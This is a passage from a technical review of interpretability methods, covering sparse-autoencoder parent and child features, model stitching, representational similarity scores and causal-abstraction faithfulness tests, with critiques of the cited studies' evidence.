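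The random baseline is too easy to beat. The method computes broad parent features by factorising their narrower children, which makes each child roughly a weighted sum of parents, so some overlap in their effects is built in. A fairer baseline would factorise groups of unrelated features in the same way and measure how well the resulting artificial parents cover those features.

### HiPACE and the equal effects of parent and child

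In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared parent concepts with their narrower child concepts in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. They took concept families from the lexical database WordNet, such as "fruit" with the children "apple", "banana" and "pear". They then added parent or child directions to the activations at layer 6 and measured how much the logit margin of the correct parent category changed.

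| Intervention | Median change in margin |
|---|---|
| Add parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add child direction | +0.0523 |
| Add parent direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
| Add random direction | −0.0003 |
| Ablate parent direction | −0.0086 |

The controls show that the effect depends on the direction and its sign, not just on the size of the push. But the equal results for parent and child do not show that the two features do the same thing. Since u = v + αr, adding a child direction also adds the parent direction. For small pushes, the effects roughly add up:

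effect of u = effect of v + α × effect of r

Equal effects therefore mean that r contributes almost nothing to the category margin. We would expect this if r only distinguishes apples from pears, but also if r did nothing at all or if the child direction were almost a copy of the parent. Agreement to four decimal places may be a hint that the directions nearly coincided.

Zhang and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion. They attribute the effect to the family's subspace as a whole, and say that separating parent from child requires perpendicular directions. The experiment would also need a second output measure, such as the logit of "apple" minus that of "banana", because the category margin can't show what r does. Ablating the parent direction changed the margin only about a sixth as much as adding it did, so the model may not rely heavily on this direction in normal use.

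### When one parent is cheaper than several children

*HiPACE* also derives when an SAE should prefer one parent feature to separate child features. Suppose k children of the same family are active at once, and that the parts specific to them, r₁ to rₖ, are perpendicular to each other and to v. The activation is then

x = kv + α(r₁ + … + rₖ)

The loss for a reconstruction is its squared error plus a penalty λ for each active feature. A dictionary with only the children reconstructs x exactly using k features, so its loss is kλ. A dictionary with only the parent uses one feature with weight k. Its reconstruction omits the α(r₁ + … + rₖ) term, which has squared length α²k, so its loss is α²k + λ.

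The parent is at least as cheap if

α²k + λ ≤ kλ, or λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With k = 4 and α² = 0.3, the threshold is 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. A penalty of 0.5 gives a loss of 2.0 for the children and 1.7 for the parent, while a penalty of 0.3 gives 1.2 for the children and 1.5 for the parent.

If only one child is active, using the parent instead is never better, because it leaves an error without reducing the number of active features. This probably applies to days of the week, since a single token rarely refers to several days. The formula therefore gives little reason to expect one "weekday" feature to replace the seven features for individual days.

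In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the parent-only solution, in which the parent replaces the children. Chanin and colleagues use it for nearly the opposite in *A is for Absorption*, where the children take over the parent's direction and the parent stops firing. The *HiPACE* appendix distinguishes the two meanings, but readers of other papers may need to check which one applies.

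The formula simplifies by comparing only two extreme dictionaries, whereas real ones can contain both parents and children. On simulated data, trained SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from Pythia is mixed. The measure Zhang and colleagues preregistered failed, with a correlation of +0.41 against a required −0.6 or lower. They then developed new measures of how parents and children appear in the dictionary and, without changing them further, tested them on new families, finding correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Using new families makes this a fair test of the new measures, but the result needs replication on other models.

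### Whether there is a correct set of features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that good dictionaries do not all contain the same features, which makes parent and child features harder to compare. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 small by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction of the model's activations, which means the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others only duplicated existing features, and some of those resembled several features in the smaller dictionary.

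One way to test whether an SAE's features can be broken down is to train a second SAE on their directions. In one experiment, this split a feature for "Einstein" into several others, including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Training for sparsity encourages an SAE to combine concepts like this because it rewards having fewer features active at once. For example, an SAE can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one.

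The feature "blue square" has two parents, "blue" and "square". Removing only the "blue" direction leaves the "square" direction in place, so the experimenter must remove the subspace spanned by all known parents.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features. They prove that, under this assumption and some conditions on the data, larger dictionaries recover a growing set of the most common atomic features, as long as the number of active features per input is appropriate. The result extends to broad (parent) features and the narrower (child) features beneath them.

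One prediction is that a broad "parent" feature can disappear as the dictionary grows and later return. A dictionary with room for only one feature about pets will learn something close to "pet". With room for two, it may learn "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", so that no feature fires on all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

They found this pattern in SAEs trained on text embeddings from a Gemini model. The table shows how often the best feature for "starts with a" fired on texts with three longer prefixes:

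| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, the feature for "ab" was roughly 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. The parent had become part of its children, much as in absorption, rather than vanishing from the activations.

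The larger dictionaries also allowed more active features per input. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller dictionaries' limit to match the largest, the dip disappeared. Tight sparsity may therefore explain the lost parent feature better than dictionary size does. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and not the intermediate activations that most interpretability work studies.

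The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since both attribute merged features to sparsity. They disagree about whether larger dictionaries with suitable sparsity would solve the problem. Peng and colleagues have some good evidence that they would. About 70% of the feature directions in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, which would be surprising if features were arbitrary. But the other 30% did not. A researcher using an existing dictionary also cannot assume that its sparsity was suitable.

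Larger dictionaries also have a geometric limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, study groups of standard SAE features that must all fire to indicate a concept. They prove that no such group can pick out a child concept exactly if some of the parent's other inputs lie inside the smallest convex region containing the child's inputs.

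Even the atomic theory does not determine how much of the parent belongs in a child's direction. Suppose "dog", with direction d and activation y, fires only when "pet", with direction p and activation x, also fires. For any positive number c,

xp + yd = (x + cy)p + y(d − cp)

Representing the narrower feature as d or as d − cp gives the same activations, with the same number of features, each firing on the same inputs. Reconstruction therefore gives no reason to prefer d over d − cp, although steering with them can have different effects, so the experimenter has to remove the parent direction p explicitly and should report which direction they used.

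Neither Leask and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues tested whether matching features have the same effect on a model's output. Until someone does, it is sensible to repeat a parent–child comparison with dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities. If the conclusion changes, it may reflect the dictionary more than the network. Leask and colleagues also recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

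### Autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy

Some SAEs are trained to keep parent and child features separate. A Matryoshka SAE adds up the reconstruction losses for several nested parts of the dictionary, such as the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000 and the whole dictionary. The first features must also reconstruct the input without the rest, so they tend to be broad and keep firing when a narrower feature is active. This reduces absorption, but *Feature Hedging* finds more hedging in the inner parts because they are effectively small dictionaries.

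Muchane and colleagues attach a small SAE to each broad feature. The small SAE runs only when the broad feature is active, and at most one of its narrower features (children) can fire. Tree SAE, from Cao and colleagues, assigns each child to a parent during training and sets the child to zero whenever the parent is inactive. In GPT-2 small, Tree SAE produced substantially more parent-child pairs that met both of Cao and colleagues' requirements than Matryoshka and other SAEs did. However, many of its features never fire.

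A tree gives each child only one parent, but "blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square". *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) introduces an SAE that can learn other arrangements. Its single best feature for a concept had 21% more causal effect than a standard SAE's, and for 20 of 26 concepts the standard SAE needed two features to exceed the effect of the new SAE's best one. The advantage shrank as more features were included. These tests show better control over concepts but do not compare parents with children.

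In a Tree SAE, the architecture requires a parent feature to be active whenever its child is, so this pattern is not evidence about the network being studied. The hierarchy also affects ablation. If the experimenter sets the parent to zero before the SAE determines which children can be active, the children are set to zero too, and the experiment measures the effect of removing the whole family. Ablating only the parent requires computing all the features first, then setting the parent to zero while leaving its children unchanged.

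## Comparing representations from different positions, layers and networks

A parent feature and its children are often in the same layer and at the same token, but a summary may be at a later token, in a deeper layer or in another network. If the detail and the summary are in the same network, the experimenter can swap each one separately and compare the effects. Comparing two networks requires a map from one set of activations to the other, and the map itself may compute part of what the experimenter attributes to the representations.

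### Summaries that gather at punctuation

Some language models collect information about a phrase at the punctuation mark that follows it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found this for sentiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, then asked how one of the characters feels about an invitation. They swapped in activations from a story with the preferences reversed and measured the change in the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous".

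| Activations swapped | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases and their commas | −75% |
| Phrases only, commas held fixed | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The two partial effects add up to the full one, so about half passed through the commas. Tigges and colleagues froze the model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from the others. Otherwise the model could have stopped attending to the altered commas.

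The summaries mattered more when the answer was further away. In stories with periods after the phrases, swapping the periods had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases. With 10 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio was 0.63, and with 22 it was 1.15.

They also tested real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while ablating random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the direction's effect comes from commas. This is true of accuracy (18 points out of 38), but the logit difference fell by 71% with ablation at every token and by 18% with ablation only at commas, which suggests about a quarter. Replacing the whole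 activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered performance about as much as removing the sentiment direction there, so commas seem to contribute little else to this task.

Other models rely on punctuation much less. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on small logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set either the activations of periods and question marks to zero, or all the others. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

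They also swapped the activation at the first period with one from another prompt, then asked about the other prompt's facts. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the other prompt slightly more than 20% of the time when the swap was in the early layers, about 60% at layer 4 and 20% afterwards. In GPT-2, the match rate also peaked at layer 4, just as swapping activations in the sentence itself stopped working. This suggests the information had moved from the sentence to its period. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

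The zeroing results call for more caution, because a token that is sufficient when the others in its layer are zeroed may not be sufficient in a normal run. In layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when every token except the question mark was zeroed, but low when only the periods were zeroed. Accuracy fell gradually as more of the other tokens were restored. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that these tokens "dilute" the question mark.

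The activation at a summary position may also encode much more than a summary. McCoy and colleagues trained separate decoders to reconstruct a sentence or list from the activation at its final period, in seven language models. The decoders recovered every simple subject–verb–object sentence word for word. They usually recovered over 85% of the lists of nouns and over half of the more complex sentences. The activations mainly encoded word order rather than grammatical roles.

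To check whether a model uses such information, McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations of the input tokens at every layer of GPT-OSS-20b with values from their formula. The model's behaviour was largely unchanged. But they replaced the activations of all the tokens together, so the result doesn't show how much the model relies on the period.

*ParaScopes* (2025) extends decoding to whole paragraphs that a model has not yet written. Its rubric grades details, terminology and tone separately, which is sensible because an activation could preserve a paragraph's tone without its details.

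### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The experimenter runs an input through the early layers of a sender network, applies a simple trained map T, and passes the result to the later layers of a receiver network:

output = receiver_late(T(sender_early(x)))

Both networks stay frozen, and only T is trained. T is usually affine, meaning it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. The sender and receiver can also be two layers of the same network.

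The usual score compares the stitched network's accuracy with the receiver's own. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) defines a similar quantity, the excess stitching risk, as the stitched network's error minus the error achievable with the receiver's own representation.

Success shows that the sender's activations distinguish the inputs well enough for the task, and that T can convert them into a form the receiver can use. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) gives strong evidence that success does not show that the two networks represent similar information, although researchers have often taken it to.

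In one experiment, a network trained to classify plain patches of colour was stitched into a network trained to classify greyscale handwritten digits, with T trained to send each colour to a different digit class. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer tested, compared with the digit network's 99% on digits. The colour patches contained no digits, so the colour network could not have passed on any information about shape.

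A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the sender represents red as (1, 0) and green as (0, 1), while the receiver represents the digit 0 as (5, 2) and the digit 1 as (1, 4). The matrix

T = [5 1; 2 4]

sends red to (5, 2) and green to (1, 4). The receiver then answers "0" for red and "1" for green, although neither network has anything to do with the other's concept. In general, an affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten chosen points, provided that the centres lie in general position in a space of at least nine dimensions.

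Smith and colleagues stitched random clusters of vectors, one for each class, into a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without using a sender network. At the later layers this reached 100% accuracy, compared with 76% for the classifier on real photographs. They also stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers. Accuracy fell when they added noise that made the random clusters overlap, which supports their view that stitching often succeeds just because the sender's classes form well-separated clusters.

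Stitching can succeed even between layers at very different depths. Hernandez and colleagues found in *Model Stitching* (2022) that small image classifiers could reach high accuracy when a late layer fed into a much earlier one. This is not good evidence that the two layers do the same job.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a good map between the representations. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that large vision models can be reliably stitched with appropriate training, so failure under one training method is weak evidence that the representations differ.

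### Making the stitching test stricter

One way to limit the map is to change what it learns to match. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compare four targets:

- **The correct labels.** This is the most permissive target and allows the colour-to-digit trick.
- **The receiver's output probabilities** on the same input.
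- **The receiver's activations** at the point where the networks join.
- **The receiver's activations at every layer** from that point up to the one before the output.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends the third target as a compromise between comparing only outputs and comparing only geometry. In the example above, the digit network might produce the same activation, say (3, 3), for a red patch and a green one, because neither contains a digit. T would then have to map both colours to (3, 3), so the stitched network could no longer distinguish them. Athanasiadis and colleagues object that this target can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that the receiver's later layers ignore. They propose the fourth target to reduce this problem.

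They also test for information that only the receiver uses. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations nearly match those for the original. They train the map on these adjusted images, with the receiver's response to them as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If the receiver uses a detail that doesn't affect the sender's activations, the adjusted image may lack it. The map then learns the wrong target and does worse on ordinary images. This resembles the abstract invariance condition for merging low-level states.

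For networks trained to use different cues, this test gave much more plausible results than ordinary stitching. It also showed less similarity between ordinary networks and those trained to resist adversarial images (images altered to cause mistakes) than earlier work had reported. But the adjusted images can look very unnatural, so some of the drop may come from how the receiver responds to such images. Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested only one architecture, ResNet-18, on two small sets of image classes.

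Another good check is to leave out whole classes when training the map. A map that only pairs red with 0 and green with 1 is unlikely to send blue to the right place. Sexton (2021) replaced a vision network's activations with mapped recordings from the visual cortex of humans and macaques, and found that the map generalised to classes left out of its training. All the brain regions tested along the ventral stream, the visual pathway involved in recognising objects, matched the network's later layers best, whereas the common account is that early regions match early layers.

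### Similarity scores and the mimic effect

Similarity scores compare activations without running one network on the other's. They are cheaper than stitching, but it isn't obvious which of them reflect behaviour. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, tested this on 19 vision networks and 20 datasets. For every pair of networks, they computed several similarity scores and several measures of how closely the networks' classifications agreed, including their mistakes. They then correlated the two:

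| Score | What it measures | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | Distance remaining after the best rotation or reflection | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | Agreement between tables of inner products for pairs of inputs | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Agreement on which pairs of inputs are most alike | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | How well a regression predicts one network's activations from the other's | 0.30 |
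| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Correlation between the best-matching directions | 0.22 |

The three best scores compare the overall geometry of the representations. Linear predictivity and CCA allow more flexible maps, which can hide differences that matter. For example, a regression could predict an untrained network's activations quite well from a trained network's.

The correlations help in choosing between scores, but even a correlation of 0.70 leaves about half the variation in behaviour unexplained. The collection also included untrained versions of four architectures, so a score could do fairly well by only separating trained networks from untrained ones. Bo and colleagues also measured behaviour by training new linear classifiers on the activations, rather than by using each network's own later layers.

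A high score can also come from the choice of inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this the mimic effect. They compared two systems that transform inputs in provably different ways. In the first, the similarity of two inputs depends on the distance between them:

k₁(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

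In the second, it depends on the angle between them:

k₂(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Suppose each input has two features, with a bird at (4, 1) and a bicycle at (1, 4). They are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin, so both systems treat them as dissimilar. A dog at (1, 1) and an aeroplane at (5, 5) are also far apart but lie in the same direction. If σ is 2, their similarity is 0.02 in the first system and 1 in the second.

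In the simulation, RSA gave the same systems a high score on a dataset of birds and bicycles and a low score on one of dogs and aeroplanes. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the dataset the modulation effect. They also found both effects with real brain recordings, and argue that the hierarchical categories in common image datasets make the mimic effect likely in practice.

As in swap tests, the remedy is to vary the inputs. If two networks might be using different features, the inputs should include cases where those features disagree.

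### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

Swap tests need a stated algorithm. Sun and Toneva, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. Their method, Congruity, works as follows:

1. Find the components in each network that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Change those components to produce variants of each network, which should still use the same algorithm.
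3. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, and vice versa.
4. Count how often each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.

Let p₁ and p₂ be these shares for the two networks. The score is

1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the networks use the same algorithm, each network should be no closer to its own variant than to the other network. Both shares are then about 0.5, and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, both shares are 1 and the score is 0. Shares of 0.8 give a score of 0.4.

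The variants show how much activations can differ while the algorithm stays the same, which gives a baseline that an ordinary similarity score lacks. A weakness of the formula is that the score is also 1 when one share is 1 and the other is 0. This could happen when one network's variants are tightly clustered and the other's are widely scattered, so the two shares are worth reporting separately.

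Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six transformers by hand to decide whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sorted the numbers and two used counting to detect duplicates. Sun and Toneva then made 100 variants of each transformer, with different architectures and weights. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm. They averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The score can therefore reflect partial similarity between algorithms, at least in this small example.

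The next comparison was between GPT-2 and Pythia models on choosing the right name to complete a sentence, a task for which earlier research had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier findings, but similar architectures and training within each family could also make the models' activations alike. The permutation test is more convincing because its variants had different architectures.

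The method avoids naming the algorithm but still requires knowing which components matter. It also needs a wide range of variants, because if they are all close to the original, two independently trained networks with the same algorithm may look different. Sun and Toneva prove bounds that relate similar activations to equivalent algorithms, but the upper bound becomes loose if an algorithm has many very different implementations.

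### Comparing vision networks concept by concept

A single score does not show which concepts two networks share. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare concepts separately. They take patches of images that a network assigns to one class and factorise its activations as

A ≈ UW

Each row of W is a concept, such as a blue jay's tail, and each column of U records how strongly one concept is present in each patch. A sparse linear regression is then trained to predict the first network's U from the second network's activations. If its predictions correlate well with the real values for "sky" but poorly for "blue jay's tail", the second network probably represents only "sky" well.

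To connect this to behaviour, they replace one column of U with values predicted from the second network. They then rebuild the first network's activations from UW, run its classification layer and check whether its answers change. As a baseline, they repeat this with values predicted from the first network's own activations, which shows how much of the change comes from regression error.

This replacement is like stitching one concept at a time. The test is harder to pass by matching clusters to labels, because the regression has to reproduce how a concept varies among images of the same class. Kondapaneni and colleagues find that concepts missing from one network explain some of the differences between networks. However, the test runs only the first network's classifier, so it does not show whether the second network uses the concept in its own decisions. Testing that would require intervening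 on the second network as well.

### When coarse training reorganises a representation

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) found that a network trained on coarse categories did not learn a blurred version of what a network trained on fine categories learns. They started with AlexNet, an image classifier trained on 1,000 categories, and found the two directions along which its activations varied most. They split the images at the median along each direction, which gave four groups of hundreds of thousands of images. They then trained a similar network from scratch to predict only which group each image belonged to.

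In the original network, the four groups overlapped when plotted along its two main directions. In the new network, they occupied separate arcs of a ring. Some separation was expected because the training rewarded it. To test whether the new representation was just a simpler version of the old one, Mehta and Bonner rebuilt the activations of coarse- and fine-trained networks from only their leading principal components, then used RSA to compare each reconstruction with brain recordings. If coarse training had only removed dimensions, the two kinds of network should have had similar RSA scores when few components were kept, but they did not.

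Networks trained on as few as eight coarse categories matched or exceeded the 1,000-category network's similarity to human and macaque brain activity. They also agreed better with people's judgments of which objects are alike. The categories had to be meaningful, since networks trained on groups based on raw pixels matched the brain less well than an untrained network.

The principal-component test rules out one simple kind of blurring, but not every way of deriving the coarse representation from the fine one. The four labels are a function of the original network's activations, so an abstraction map from those activations to the labels exists by construction. The two networks can therefore agree on the labels even though they organise images differently. Mehta and Bonner did not intervene on the networks' activations, so their results do not show whether changing a category in one network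 has the same effect as changing it in the other.

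## Working out where a partial match holds

Most of the tests so far produce a score, often well above chance but well short of perfect. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an explanation that passes 70% of its swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. It can be misleading, because in the threshold network the neuron for *a* matches 70% of the predictions for a variable that depends on *a* + *b*.

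If the failures are concentrated in one kind of input, the experimenter can work out which inputs the explanation covers and often what it is missing.

### The average and the worst case

Faithfulness is the degree to which a high-level description matches the network. IIA measures it as an average over pairs. Some researchers instead use the worst case, the largest mismatch that any intervention produces, which can give a very different result.

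In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, for example, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) generated a transformer's weights from a program that ranks the tokens in a list, then tested a false description of it. The description is right unless the first token is the smallest, in which case it gives that token the highest rank instead of the lowest. For random lists of 15 tokens, it is wrong on only one list in 15, but the error in that token's rank is then as large as possible.

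The average is easier to estimate than the worst case, which a random sample may not include. If an error affects a share p of inputs, about 3/p random tests give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is 45 tests for an error on one input in 15, and 3,000 for one in 1,000. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of tests they needed grew in proportion to the error's rarity and did not depend on the size of the transformer.

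If answers are scored only as right or wrong, one failed pair brings the worst-case score over single pairs to zero, so that score is not very informative. Averaging within each kind of input and reporting the lowest average is more useful. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) allows this by using separate rules to combine errors over interventions and over environments (distributions of background conditions).

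Small errors in the logits may or may not change the answer. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives a bound for a simplified network that stands in for the original. For any ε, after matching interventions,

P(different answers) ≤ P(margin ≤ 2ε) + P(largest logit error > ε)

The margin is the original network's logit for its top answer minus its logit for the runner-up. If the margin is more than 2ε and no logit is off by more than ε, the answer stays the same, because the top answer's logit can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε. For example, with ε = 0.5, if 3% of cases have a margin of 1 or less and 2% have a logit error above 0.5, the answers differ in at most 5% of cases.

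Méloux and colleagues propose a broader average, the causal abstraction error. It can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, change several variables at once, and add noise to the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. In tests on six pairs of valid and invalid explanations that they constructed, their measure distinguished all six pairs, while IIA distinguished two. Distinguishing two of the six required disturbing the supposedly irrelevant parts. Because they designed both the measure and the failures, its success on all six is not very surprising, but the failures that IIA missed are still a concern.

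### Sorting inputs by which swaps work

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe a method for finding the inputs on which an explanation works:

1. **Keep the inputs that the network answers correctly.**
2. **Take a candidate location** for the variable, from DAS or any other method.
3. **Swap between every pair of inputs in both directions**, and link two inputs if both swaps match the prediction. Then look for a large group, or "bucket", in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Remove it and repeat if necessary. The inputs left over form the last bucket.
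4. **Train a classifier** to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, using either labelled properties of the input or SAE features.

The 2021 study of natural-language inference also searched for a large group of inputs, but required every pair in the group to match. Allowing 2% of pairs to fail prevents a few errors from breaking up a group. The classifier helps rule out groups that the search found by chance, since membership in such a group is unlikely to follow a rule that also works on new inputs.

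With 512 inputs, the method takes 261,632 runs for one variable at one location, because it swaps between every pair of inputs in both directions.

### How the groups reveal a missing variable

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a logic task with six tokens. Let o1 be true if the third and fifth tokens differ, o2 if the first and sixth differ, and o3 if the second and fourth are the same. The correct output is

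(o1 and o2) or o3

They started with an algorithm whose only variable was the output. Using DAS, they found a location in layer 7, before the final token, where swaps had the predicted effect 78% of the time.

This is about what we would expect if the location carried only o3. A swap would then give the base the source's o3 but leave the base's o1 and o2 in place, while the algorithm predicts the source's whole output. If o1, o2 and o3 are independent and each is true half the time, the pairs divide as follows:

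| o1 and o2 both true in the base? | Both true in the source? | Share of pairs | Swaps that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 9/16 | All |
| Yes | Yes | 1/16 | All |
| No | Yes | 3/16 | Half |
| Yes | No | 3/16 | Half |

In the third row, for example, the prediction is always "true", but the network outputs the source's o3. The total is 13/16, or 81%.

Swaps fail only between inputs where o1 and o2 are both true and inputs where they are not. Li and colleagues' search found these two groups. In the larger group, o1 and o2 are never both true, so the output equals o3 and the location seems to carry the whole output. In the smaller group, the output is always true, so swaps within the group match regardless of what the location carries. The algorithm therefore needs a variable that distinguishes the groups, o4 = (o1 and o2).

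They then repeated the method for o4. DAS found one location that carried o4 almost perfectly and an earlier one, in layer 5, that matched only partly. Sorting the inputs by swaps at the earlier location produced a group in which o1 was always false, which suggested splitting o4 into o1 and o2. This group doesn't show which of the two the location carries, because o4 is false throughout and would stay false if either part were swapped. A separate search over all the variables found o1 at the layer 5 location.

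The two rounds recovered the full algorithm, starting from the output alone. They also distinguished it from (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3), which gives the same answer for every input but has no step that computes o4.

This is a good demonstration, but the case is easy because Li and colleagues knew the formula and could check whether o1, o2 and o3 explained each group. In a real task, someone has to recognise what the inputs in a group have in common. SAE features can help with this, and in the demonstration a classifier using them largely agreed with one using the labels.

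### Entity binding and factual recall

The second test used Gemma 2 2B Instruct. Each prompt listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and ended with a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer through the position of the right statement in the list. Li and colleagues swapped the whole activation vector at the last token in layer 15.

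Only 24% of pairs were linked. A link requires both directions to work, so the IIA could be anywhere from 24% to 62%. The good group mostly contained questions about the first three statements or the last one, while the remaining inputs were mostly about the six in between. Earlier research had found the same pattern by plotting the score for each position.

| Rule for choosing inputs | IIA | Pairs linked |
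|---|---|---|
| Question is about statement 1, 2, 3 or 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Classifier using SAE features | 98% | 97% |

The position hypothesis therefore works well for part of the list, where swaps between different positions change the predicted answer. The SAE classifier's higher score suggests that something besides position also matters. But a classifier can also raise its score by accepting fewer inputs, so the share it accepts should appear next to the score.

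The third test used the RAVEL benchmark and Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues trained a subspace to carry a city's language without affecting the city's other attributes. The subspace's IIA on new pairs was only 14.3%. Sorting the inputs produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The large remainder had a very low IIA.

Li and colleagues are too generous in describing the subspace as faithful within these languages. If both cities are English-speaking, the algorithm predicts that the swap will leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect would score 100%. The groups help explain where the 14.3% comes from, but they are not evidence that the subspace carries language, even for English and Spanish. Anyone using the newer method should adopt the 2021 study's rule that each group must include a pair for which the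 algorithm predicts a changed answer, or preferably a stricter rule.

The method also depends on starting with a reasonable task and candidate variable. Li and colleagues mostly tested one variable at a time, and warn that large groups may be hard to find when several variables interact.

### Combining partial algorithms

Different algorithms may explain a model's behaviour on different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Swaps suggested that the model still held the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and held only their total by layer 11. In the layers between, no partial sum scored perfectly, but X + Y did better than X + Z or Y + Z, which makes sense because the model reads from left to right.

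Their solution is to divide the inputs among several algorithms. For example, a combined algorithm might work as follows:

| Inputs | Intermediate value | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is 3 or less | P = X + Y | P + Z | (2, 5, 4): 7, then 11 |
| X is 4 to 6 | P = Y + Z | X + P | (5, 2, 4): 6, then 11 |
| X is 7 or more | P = X + Y + Z | P | (8, 1, 2): 11 |

The last row is the trivial model, which always scores perfectly if the location determines the answer but does not show how the network reached the total. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report two numbers, faithfulness (the IIA) and strength (the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model). Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength.

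To divide the inputs, they choose a minimum IIA. For each algorithm, they rank the inputs by how well swaps with other inputs work, then add inputs in that order as long as the group's IIA stays at or above the minimum. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the process on the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end are assigned to the trivial model.

They also tested this on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (not True and False)". When they required an IIA of 100%, each single algorithm covered about half of the inputs or fewer, while two combinations of algorithms covered 75% and 88%. When they required only 80%, each algorithm covered every input on its own, so combining them made no difference.

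The higher coverage comes partly from having more options. The procedure chooses inputs after seeing which swaps worked, so adding an algorithm can only help it find more successes. It also scores swaps only between inputs assigned to the same algorithm, so it would miss all the failures in Li and colleagues' logic task, which were between groups. The combination would be more convincing if a simple rule, such as one based on the size of X, predicted which algorithm applies to new inputs.

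### Putting error bars on a score

A score from a limited number of tests is only an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as an estimate of the average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. If the experimenter fixes the number of tests n in advance and draws them independently, the true average lies within

±√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

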